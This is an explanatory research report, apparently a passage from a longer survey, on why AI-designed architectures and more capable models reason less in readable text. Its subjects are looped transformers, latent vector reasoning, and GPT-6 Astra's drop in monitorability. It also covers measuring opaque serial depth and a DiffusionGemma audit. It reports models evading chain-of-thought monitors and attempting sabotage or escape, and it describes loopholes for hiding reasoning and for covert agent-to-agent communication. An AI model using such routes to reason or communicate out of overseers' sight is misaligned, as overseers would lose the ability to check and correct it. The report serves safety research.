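The researchers contrast Glia's design with a program from FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to rewrite code and keeps the versions with the best scores. That program combined several measurements using unexplained weights and thresholds. With 100 simulations each, Glia's best designs were about 1.3 times as fast as FunSearch's, so the more readable designs weren't slower here. However, the researchers judged readability by looking at the code, and didn't test whether other engineers could predict what each program would do.

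*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) instructs a language model to explain why each proposed network architecture should work and to name a result that would disprove the explanation. This gives people a claim they can check, though checking it is harder for a network than for Glia's rule, because the network's behaviour also depends on millions of trained weights.

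### Why the designs look ordinary

One explanation is that the AI designers learned from people. They trained on human research, and most also started from human papers or designs. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports this influence in an agent that spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. The agent tended to return to papers it already knew, and it rediscovered several established results. When the researchers suggested five example directions, it tried versions of all five.

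AI designs should therefore remain recognisable for as long as their ideas come mainly from human research. That could change as AI systems build up their own research records. In ASI-Arch, ideas from the system's own experiments were more common among the best designs than among the rest.

The other explanation is that the searches left little room for anything strange.

| Search | What people fixed in advance | Scale |
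|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | Everything except the attention layer, whose inputs and outputs had to keep the same form | Up to 1.3 billion weights |
| Genesys | A block repeated through the model; only 5% of attempts designed one from scratch | Up to 350 million weights |
| Safdar and Saadeldin's agent | An unusual kind of attention, and one change per experiment | About 100 experiments, typically a few hours each |
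| Auto-Research Arena | The data, the quality threshold and limits on resources | About 50 million weights and ten minutes of training at the start |

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released language model, includes a five-level scale for AI's autonomy in architecture design. At level 4, people set the targets and limits, and AI does the searching, training and testing. At level 5, AI also chooses the research directions. ASI-Arch fits level 4, because people decided it should work on linear attention.

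The search procedure also affects how far an agent departs from existing designs. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had to keep a change if it improved the result and discard it otherwise. They attribute most of the agent's preference for small changes to this rule. Yet the agent overturned one standard design choice because the problem was unfamiliar. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that language models' proposals improve quickly and then stop improving, but that a conventional search starting from that point can find further improvements. Combining the two might therefore produce designs that differ more from human ones than a language model would alone.

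If AI systems find familiar designs mainly because of human papers, giving them more freedom should still produce familiar designs, but if the main cause is narrow searches, more freedom should produce stranger ones. *Auto-Research Arena* slightly supports the first explanation, because its agents had much more freedom than ASI-Arch and still found ideas close to human ones. But its networks were tiny, so it can't rule out the second.

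People and AI systems may also find similar designs because those designs work well. AutoML-Zero rediscovered small neural networks without any papers to copy, but nobody has shown that large language models would do the same.

### An experiment nobody has done

The public evidence covers the designs in much more detail than the trained networks. None of the studies of AI-designed language models described here appears to have measured whether people can explain the resulting weights better or worse than the weights of human-designed models. Cheng and colleagues explicitly leave the intelligibility of their designs to future work.

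Older research on architecture search does not fill this gap.

- In Zheng, Wang and colleagues' *Disentangled Neural Architecture Search* (2020), "interpretable" refers to the search process and not to the trained network.
- *A Survey on Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes evolved image classifiers that people could explain, including one that judged whether a hand was open from the lowest value in one area of the picture. All of these classifiers were shallow.
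- *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective Neural Architecture Search* (2021) describes a search that rewarded both accuracy and an approximate measure of interpretability. It found that improving one eventually harmed the other. This shows that a search can take interpretability into account, but it doesn't compare human designers with AI ones.

A direct comparison could start with ten human linear-attention designs and ten of ASI-Arch's, which are all public. Researchers would train each design three times from different random starting weights, keeping the number of weights and the data the same for all designs. ASI-Arch's small experiments averaged about 5.6 GPU hours, so the 60 runs would take roughly 340 GPU hours.

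A better architecture reaches a lower loss from the same data, so researchers can't match networks on size, data and final loss at once. They could instead compare the networks twice, once after training on the same amount of data and once using copies saved when each network reached the same loss. If the AI-found networks were harder to explain only in the first comparison, their lower loss might be the reason.

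To measure interpretability, one group of researchers would study parts of each network without knowing whether a person or an AI designed it, and write down what each part seems to do. A second group would use these explanations to predict how the network's output would change if a part were switched off, and then test the predictions. Researchers should spend the same amount of time on both kinds of design, including time to adapt existing tools, since otherwise the human designs might score better only because researchers know them better.

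The same test could help separate the two explanations for why the designs look familiar. Researchers could run searches with and without human papers, and with narrow and wide limits on what AI may change. Cheng and colleagues tried part of this by removing access to papers, and the improvement over the first 300 designs fell from 4.1 to 3.4 percentage points. They did not report whether the designs became less familiar, and the language models had already learned from human research during training.

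Networks with 20 million weights are too small to show whether a design leaves more of a capable model's reasoning hidden. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with models that can solve problems in several steps, which would cost far more.

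## Why do more capable models reason less in readable text?

The leading laboratories already have such models. People came up with most of the main ideas behind them, but overseers find the newest ones harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. The explanation starts with what forces a model to write its reasoning down.

### Why a transformer has to write down long reasoning

Suppose a model has to follow 500 instructions, each of which uses the result of the one before, so it can't work on them in parallel. A leading model has around 100 layers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. If each instruction takes two layers, the model has followed 50 by the end of its last layer, and then it has to produce a token.

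Attention doesn't remove this limit. At each new token, layer 60 can read what layer 59 computed for earlier tokens, but layer 1 can't. A result from the last layer can therefore return to the first only as a written token. For 500 instructions, the model has to write down its progress, read it back and continue at least nine times.

Developers trained models to reason in text because it made them more capable, and the readable record was a side effect. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years ago researchers expected AI agents to reason entirely in lists of numbers, which would have left overseers with only the agents' behaviour to judge. Korbak calls it lucky that models reason in text instead. That could change if models no longer needed text for long reasoning, or if they could do more reasoning between one token and the next.

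### Feeding vectors back and repeating layers

A model normally turns the vector (a list of numbers) at its last layer into a token, which becomes its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called Coconut that skips the token and uses the vector itself as the next input. One marker switches the model into this mode and another back to words.

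The researchers started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained it on ordinary written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or more vectors, and in each later stage they replaced another step. Training scored only the remaining text, so the vectors didn't have to mean the same as the missing sentences, as long as they helped the model predict what came next.

In one test, the model had to find a valid path through many statements, each linking one concept to another. When GPT-2 wrote its steps in words, it often committed to a wrong path early and then invented links. Coconut became more accurate as the researchers let it use more vectors. They also made it switch back to words partway through to see what it would write next. A vector could represent several possible next steps at once, and the model ruled out the bad ones later.

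Coconut is slow to train because each vector depends on the one before it. With ordinary training text, every token is available from the start, so the computer can process them all at the same time. Models also learn to reason in words from the huge amount of reasoning people have written down, but no such collection exists for vectors.

A looped transformer still writes every token but does more computation before each one. Astral Codex Ten describes a four-layer network that runs its middle two layers three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so four layers do the work of eight. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a looped model called Huginn. The Decoder's *Huginn* explains that the training software randomly chose how many times to repeat the central block, from 1 to 64, with low numbers much more common. On mathematics tests, Huginn beat several open models with twice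 as many weights.

A German team later tested looping in a 12-layer network that could run each layer up to three times. According to The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory*, the looped network scored 22% higher on mathematics than the same network without loops. It also scored 6.4% higher than an ordinary 36-layer network that did the same amount of computation. Loops hardly helped with everyday knowledge, because a network has to store facts in its weights and repeating a layer adds no weights. So looping appeals to anyone who wants better reasoning from a smaller network, even if they aren't trying to hide the reasoning.

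Here is how far each design could compute before producing a readable word, if the network had 100 layers:

| Design | What returns to the first layer | Layers of computation before the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The written token | 100 |
| Looped transformer that runs all its layers three times | A vector, twice, and then the written token | 300 |
| Coconut with ten vectors in a row | Ten vectors | 1,100 |

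A looped transformer has to write something after a certain number of loops, but Coconut could in principle keep reasoning without writing anything for as long as its developers allowed. This makes it closer to the latent reasoning in *AI 2027*.

### How much more a vector could carry

If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If its vectors contain 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, one vector can hold 5,000 × 16 = 80,000 bits, about 4,800 times as much as a token.

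The 80,000 bits are an upper limit on what a vector could hold, and nobody has measured a model using that much. Many of the numbers in a vector vary together, so they partly repeat the same information. The last few bits of each number often don't affect what the network does next. Tokens also carry less than their maximum, because much of any sentence is predictable.

The comparison is also misleading because an ordinary transformer already passes vectors from earlier tokens to later ones through attention. But it can't send them back to the first layer, as Coconut does. Coconut may therefore benefit more from the extra layers of computation than from the extra bits.

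A larger capacity doesn't make a model proportionally smarter. Even GPT-2's vectors have several hundred times the capacity of its tokens, yet Coconut clearly outperformed written reasoning only on certain problems that required a lot of search. Researchers could measure how much of this capacity a model uses by rounding the numbers in its vectors more and more coarsely until its answers got worse.

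### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that it was a looped transformer. Some safety researchers took this as a step towards the hidden reasoning they had warned about. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Depth here means how many steps a model can compute in a row before it has to write something. If depth is what matters for oversight, it makes no difference whether the steps come from repeated layers or separate ones. OpenAI has not published how many layers GPT-4 or Astra has, so Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with invented figures of 120 and 180, respectively. Nobody would have protested if OpenAI had built an ordinary transformer with 180 layers. If working out a harmful plan took 1,000 layers, either model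 would have to write part of it down.

Looped layers might be easier to study than the same number of separate layers. The network uses the same weights in every loop, so its vectors have to keep a similar format, and researchers may be able to turn them into words after each loop.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was more worried about what would come next. OpenAI might have trained Astra to use more loops than the company currently allows, in which case it could easily increase the number later. With an ordinary transformer, developers who add layers have to retrain the model. Huginn could make good use of 64 loops, although its training had rarely used so many. Greenblatt also feared that competitors would copy the technique and take it further.

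Pachocki shares some of this concern. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that Pachocki warned against a race toward AI that people can't monitor. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. Constantin adds that under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers file the kind of monitorability reports the paper requested with the EU's AI Office.

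It isn't clear how much further developers can increase looping. Every loop uses computing power, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between more loops per token and more tokens. Published models have not moved steadily towards more loops. Huginn, from 2025, used 32 on average in training. Ouro, from the same year, used four, and Loopie, a larger model from July 2026, uses two.

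The AI model Claude Fable estimated for Astral Codex Ten that doubling a network's depth with loops would bring 3% of the improvement between one generation of models and the next, while doubling the number of real layers would bring 25%. This is a rough guess, and the German team found the opposite for mathematics in a small network. Only experiments on the largest models could settle the question, and no laboratory has published any.

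### What OpenAI's tests of Astra found

Astra was harder to monitor than previous models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests, on 3 September. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the report as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so the decline can't be due only to Astra writing less.

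OpenAI also tested Astra's chain-of-thought controllability. In such a test, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Models used to be very bad at this. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", but the model used it, noted its mistake and then used it four more times.

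In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time, and OpenAI considered models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. The system card's results were very different, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*:

| Model | Controllability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These three figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The March figure was for longer reasoning, of 10,000 characters, and models are less able to control their reasoning when it is longer. So part of the difference between 0.3% and 60.9% comes from the length of the reasoning tested. This doesn't affect the rise from 16.1% to 60.9%.

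A high score shows what a model can do on request, but doesn't show that it hides anything in normal use. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra also triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a model that is harder to monitor might trigger fewer warnings even if it behaved no better.

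OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with software tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The decline has continued since. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests, the November model GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitors that could see its reasoning and its actions still caught specific attempts at sabotage or escape.

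### Four causes in the development process

Looping can't be the whole explanation, since Pachocki said monitorability was also falling for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examined four possible causes: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. According to Inc. Russia, the paper covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

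The researchers used two proxies that are easier to measure than monitorability itself. The first was controllability, meaning how well a model can control its reasoning text, because a model that can do this may produce misleading text. The second was no-CoT capability, meaning how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. If a model can do a task this way, any text it does write may not reveal how it did the task.

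| Possible cause | What OpenAI found | How automated research might add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No-CoT capability rises as models get better at predicting text | AI agents search for changes that improve prediction |
| Architecture | Some changes raise no-CoT capability | Agents find and test more such changes |
| Reinforcement learning | It can raise controllability | Agents create more tasks for models to train on |
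| Model-generated data | It can raise controllability | A successor learns from text that its predecessors wrote |

The last column is an inference from these findings, and OpenAI did not test it.

The result for reinforcement learning is surprising because the March study found the opposite. There, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers cut controllability to less than a tenth of its earlier level. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to control its reasoning, but if the training also rewards following detailed instructions, the model might learn to follow them in its reasoning too. If so, developers can influence controllability through the rewards they choose.

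OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning in practice. But the researchers thought the two proxies together indicated that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they became more intelligent.

The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. In May 2026, it warned that models might become harder to monitor. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the changes were happening faster than the institute had expected.

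Models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning (no-CoT capability) rose especially sharply. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Both times are estimates for a person, and the model may need only seconds.

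With a limit of 40 minutes, Astra probably still has to write down much of its reasoning for a task that would take an expert several days. The institute therefore considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Better prediction improves unwritten reasoning

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and people often leave out the steps that led them to what they wrote. If a text contains "17 × 24 =", the next token depends on a multiplication that the writer did elsewhere. A model that can multiply within its layers assigns 408 a higher probability and so gets a lower loss. Similarly, a programmer may think for an hour about a line of code and then write only the line. A model that gets better at predicting such text has to do more of the missing reasoning internally.

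*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, contains OpenAI's record of how well its models predict the company's own code. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower values are better. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |

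The percentages come from reversing the logarithm, so a loss of 0.76 corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.76), or about 47%. The differences include the change from early ChatGPT to a system that can solve well-known open problems, even though they look small.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining consistently have higher no-CoT capability once developers have finished training them. The post adds that architectural improvements such as looping can increase it further. It asks all leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

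OpenAI's record fits this account, because readable reasoning was most useful while pretraining was making little progress. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models improved greatly in that period, mainly because developers taught them to reason at length in text. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and Astra's jump in no-CoT capability came soon afterwards.

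This timing doesn't prove that better prediction caused the jump. Astra reportedly introduced looping in the same period, and that might have raised no-CoT capability instead. A laboratory could test this by training looped and ordinary models to the same loss and comparing what they can solve without written reasoning. The curve itself is also uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data.

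### The cost of writing

Developers also have a financial reason to reduce written reasoning. Hao and colleagues observe that most tokens in a chain of thought only make the text fluent and contribute little to the reasoning, yet the model uses nearly the same computing power on each one. A company that answers millions of questions can save money by training its models to write less.

Models that reason less in readable text can be harder to oversee. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a developer who considers only the computing cost of a correct answer would choose the more powerful model.

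### The same pressure under any designer

Suppose a search compares two changes to a model. One lets the model do more reasoning between tokens, and the other makes its written reasoning more complete. If the search scores designs by their pretraining loss, only the first change can improve the score. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, although it makes the model far more capable. If the search scores designs by cost, the second change may lower a design's score, because it adds tokens.

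A human engineer, a program that makes random mutations and an AI agent would all keep the first change if they relied on these scores. This doesn't require any intent to make the model unreadable. The agents in *Auto-Research Arena*, for example, adopted looping only to use fewer weights.

The decline in readable reasoning under human designers is a reason to expect a similar decline from automated research, but it is weak evidence that AI designers are worse than human ones. Some successful searches may not have this effect. Extra loops slow a model down, so a search that scores models partly on speed might reject them. Developers could also include monitorability in the score if they had a good way to measure it.

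Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability that models lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought contains a lot of information about its final output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it avoids the danger of teaching the model to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it. This would not help if a model did all its reasoning internally and wrote a plausible summary afterwards, since the summary could predict the answer without showing how the model reached it.

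AI systems that design other AI systems could make the decline in readable reasoning much faster, even if they don't change its direction. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its models' loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. But Pachocki thinks AI could produce a large number of advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. He also expects AI to help with monitoring, but probably not quickly enough to keep up. This is one reason he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity. When the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, he expects more new capabilities and further deterioration in today's main methods of checking whether a model is aligned.

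## Can the opacity of a new design be measured?

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through a readable step. Researchers have only recently defined it precisely, and Jakub Pachocki was referring to it when he defended GPT-6 Astra by comparing its depth to GPT-4's. A developer can calculate it from a system's design before training, so it could serve as a check on designs that an AI proposes.

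### Counting the steps between readable words

Counting layers is simpler, but nobody has defined exactly what a layer is. Some layers contain more consecutive steps than others, and an AI could invent a component that isn't clearly a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead treats the whole computation as a circuit. Each node performs one simple operation on one or two numbers and passes on the result. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path through it, so doing more operations in parallel doesn't add to the depth.

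Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two results. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, since each step halves how many are left. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output:

- **First layer:** multiply the input by a weight (1 step) and apply ReLU (1 step).
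- **Second layer:** multiply by the weights (1), add four results (2) and apply ReLU (1).
- **Output:** multiply by the weights (1) and add four results (2).

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

A language model runs once for every token it writes, so the researchers join all the runs into one large circuit and mark the nodes that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, these are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two marked nodes that doesn't pass through another marked node. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has hardly more opaque serial depth than one that writes ten, because every token ends a path.

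Many circuits can compute the same thing, so depth is defined as that of the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, any system would look shallow, because a giant table could list the answer to every possible input. Nobody can search through all the circuits, so researchers calculate the depth of one and use it as an upper limit. The estimate may be too high and cause a false alarm, but it can't make a deep design look shallow as long as the right nodes are marked.

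### What counts as readable

Choosing which nodes to mark can change the result a thousandfold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from looking at a node, or by asking what training optimised that node to do.

Testing people's understanding requires a trained model. On 10 September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a version of the measure that relies on the training recipe instead. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out the same rules in a longer paper. A model's tokens count as readable if they meet four conditions:

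1. **They began as human material.** Pretraining taught the model to produce text, code, images or audio at that point.
2. **There are no new symbols.** Nearly every token got its meaning from pretraining, or has a meaning that people assigned, such as a marker for the end of a text. Coconut's vectors fail this condition, and so do extra tokens that a model learns to reason with but that have no human meaning.
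3. **The old symbols have no new use.** Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats its tokens as a code for some other kind of data.
4. **Training doesn't reach back through them.** In ordinary training, the program never calculates how a slight change to a written token would have helped the next step. If it did, the tokens could drift away from their human meanings.

The third condition closes a loophole. Suppose a developer takes a model that reasons in vectors and trains one translator to turn each vector into a long passage of text and another to turn the text back into the vector. All the reasoning now passes through English words, but the words may only store numbers. Sheffield and colleagues count this system as deep. An AI designer that had to keep depth low might design a similar system, so reviewers need to see how a model will be trained as well as its architecture.

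### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token), and S is the context length (how many tokens the model can take in at once). The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

Most of the depth comes from addition. Each layer contains four large sums whose size depends on the width, and attention adds up information from as many as S tokens. The 17 consists of 7 steps for a smaller sum within attention, 2 more because one of the four large sums has four times as many terms as the others, and 8 for everything else.

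Take a model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context length of 131,072 (2¹⁷). Each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the model's depth is 8,600. Here is how some changes would affect it:

| Design | Depth | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,600 | 1 |
| Twice the context length | 8,700 | 1.01 |
| Twice the width | 9,000 | 1.05 |
| Every layer runs twice | about 17,200 | 2 |
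| 1,000 latent reasoning steps in a row | about 8.6 million | 1,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that writes out its chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any company's secret model were more than twice that deep. The looped design is therefore about as deep as the deepest open model, while the latent reasoning design is about 500 times deeper.

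They also estimate that ordinary transformers are getting about 22% deeper per year. At that rate, running every layer twice adds as much depth as three and a half years of normal growth, and 1,000 latent steps add as much as 34 years. The estimate is rough because it assumes training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep using it in the same way.

The number of loops doesn't always determine the depth of a looped transformer. A transformer stores results from each layer so that later tokens can read them through attention. Huginn's developers proposed a version that saves memory by sharing this storage between loops. An early loop for one token can then read what a late loop produced for the previous token, so a chain of hidden computation can continue from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues note that the depth of this version grows in proportion to the length of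 the text. A reviewer who knew only that a model used two loops per token could badly underestimate the model's depth.

Depths can be compared only if they were calculated with the same method. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Redwood's method gives a depth of 1,954 by hand and 1,976 by the formula. Google DeepMind's method gives 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. Redwood's numbers are lower mainly because its circuits can combine several operations into one step. Because the method affects the result, Redwood suggests reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

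Even then, the choice of model for comparison matters. Pachocki's factor of two was relative to GPT-4, released in 2023. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

### Screening designs before training

Google DeepMind's calculator can work out an architecture's depth from its code in a few seconds, while doing it by hand can take hours. If AI agents proposed 1,000 architectures a day, a developer could check all of them and set aside any that were, say, 50% deeper than its current model. This would catch an edit that looks harmless in the code but sends a layer's output back through the same layer several times. The developer wouldn't have to train a network to learn that the edit allowed more hidden reasoning.

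The calculator is less reliable for unfamiliar designs. It needed rules for about 75 basic operations to handle Gemma 3, and a person has to write a new rule whenever a design uses an operation it doesn't support. AI-designed architectures may need new rules more often than human-designed ones.

Small differences between designs may not mean much either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Yet the same calculator later gave a depth of 21,235 for Google's mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for the larger, ordinary Gemma 4 31B. Both figures are upper limits, so part of the difference may come from the calculator. It is better at detecting large jumps in depth, such as those caused by a change to latent reasoning.

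A limit on depth could also distort the search. If agents get credit only for designs below the limit, they may find ones that hide more reasoning in ways that depth doesn't measure.

### What depth leaves out

Redwood left most effects of post-training, the training that follows pretraining, out of its measure because nobody can know them in advance. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the measure still counts its tokens as readable. Developers can also train a model to do reasoning in one pass through its layers that it used to write out in several steps, and its depth stays the same.

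Depth limits how many steps a model can take between words, but models differ in how much they achieve with those steps. OpenAI found that no-CoT capability also rises as models get better at predicting text, so extra depth may explain only part of Astra's large improvement. A developer would have to measure no-CoT capability separately after training.

Groups of agents cause a different problem, because they could share parts of their stored internal results instead of writing messages to each other. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that this could allow a worrying amount of hidden communication while adding little depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also measuring the total computation used by any group of models that communicate without readable tokens. By that measure, 1,000 agents linked this way count for 1,000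 times as much as one. The total also rises whenever developers build larger models, so it is mainly useful for spotting very big jumps.

Depth can make a model look more dangerous than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, uses a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. The procedure runs twice in each of the model's 61 layers and adds about 100 steps each time, for a total of about 12,200. It can't do any dangerous reasoning because it involves so few numbers and no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. The longest path that avoids the rescaling is only 25% shorter, because other long computations run alongside it.

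A reviewer could reasonably make an exception for DeepSeek's rescaling, but other cases are less clear. Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, is unusually deep because it uses a relative of DeltaNet, the linear attention design that ASI-Arch started its search from. Sheffield and colleagues consider this depth somewhat concerning, but less so than if it came from extra layers. ASI-Arch's own designs are probably also moderately deeper than ordinary transformers, although nobody seems to have published a calculation.

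Depth also doesn't measure whether people understand why a design works. Sheffield and colleagues measure only the finished system, not the process that trained it, so a model's depth would stay the same if an AI replaced its optimiser with a neural network that nobody could explain. The number of steps doesn't show what the steps accomplish, either. Thompson's evolved circuit used only 32 cells, and people still couldn't fully explain it.

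### An audit of DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind has examined a model with an unusual design more thoroughly. An ordinary model writes one token after another, but DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Along with each draft, it passes a vector for each position to the next revision. This vector blends the candidate words according to their probabilities. For example, if "cat" has a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is 60% of the vector for "cat" plus 40% of the vector for "dog".

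In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the automatic calculator to compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model Google developed it from.

| Model | Depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the drafts and vectors are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

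The highest figure applies if the model makes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make its depth about a third as large.

To test whether the vectors were readable, the researchers removed most of the information from them. In one version, they kept only the words that the model gave a probability above 3%. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests, so a short list of words for each position was enough.

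Those words could still have been a private code, so the researchers collected the model's drafts for 800 user prompts and compared the words on each list with the final text. Even in the earliest drafts, more than 85% matched or resembled a final word in or near the same position. Most of the vectors' useful content seemed to be guesses about the answer. When the researchers kept the eight most likely words instead, many had no clear connection to the final text. These were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out hidden reasoning.

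Other tests measured how well a monitor could work out what a model had done from its written reasoning and answer. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. However, the answers were several blocks long, and DiffusionGemma finishes each block before it starts the next, so readable text still separated the blocks. The tests might have missed reasoning hidden within a single block.

Finally, the researchers looked for ways of reasoning that an ordinary model couldn't use. They asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the explanation. It wrote 9, worked out the explanation below it, then went back and changed the answer to 8. A reader of the finished text would see an answer followed by reasons, although the model worked partly in the opposite order.

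In another task, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". Sometimes it wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it. Because the 3 didn't appear in the answer, an overseer would have to read the drafts to see that the model had used it. Giving all the drafts to an automatic monitor would make monitoring more expensive.

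### Would the same audit work on other designs?

Under Redwood's rules, DiffusionGemma has a high depth regardless of what this audit found, because pretraining on human text did not give blends of word vectors a meaning. Sheffield and colleagues consider the audit worthwhile, but they expect this kind of analysis to become less effective as models grow, and they doubt that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought.

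Engels and colleagues also warn that treating translated vectors as readable could lead people to overlook deceptive reasoning. The vectors may be easy to translate because DiffusionGemma's design keeps them close to the vectors for words, and a large amount of reinforcement learning could change that. The lower depth therefore depends on evidence about one trained model, so a developer who proposes a similar design can't assume a similarly low depth before training.

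The researchers hope that others will use their work as a template for auditing new designs. The depth calculation and the monitoring tests should transfer easily to other models that write text. The test that reduces vectors to a few words only works where a model passes on vectors related to its vocabulary. Researchers could try it between the loops of a looped transformer or between Coconut's latent steps. It would be harder to apply to DeltaNet's memory, which has no obvious translation into a list of words. Engels and colleagues had trouble reading DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers in this way.

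Other AI models trained to describe vectors in words might help when simpler methods fail. People would then have to check that the descriptions were accurate and not just plausible, for example by using them to predict the effect of altering a vector.

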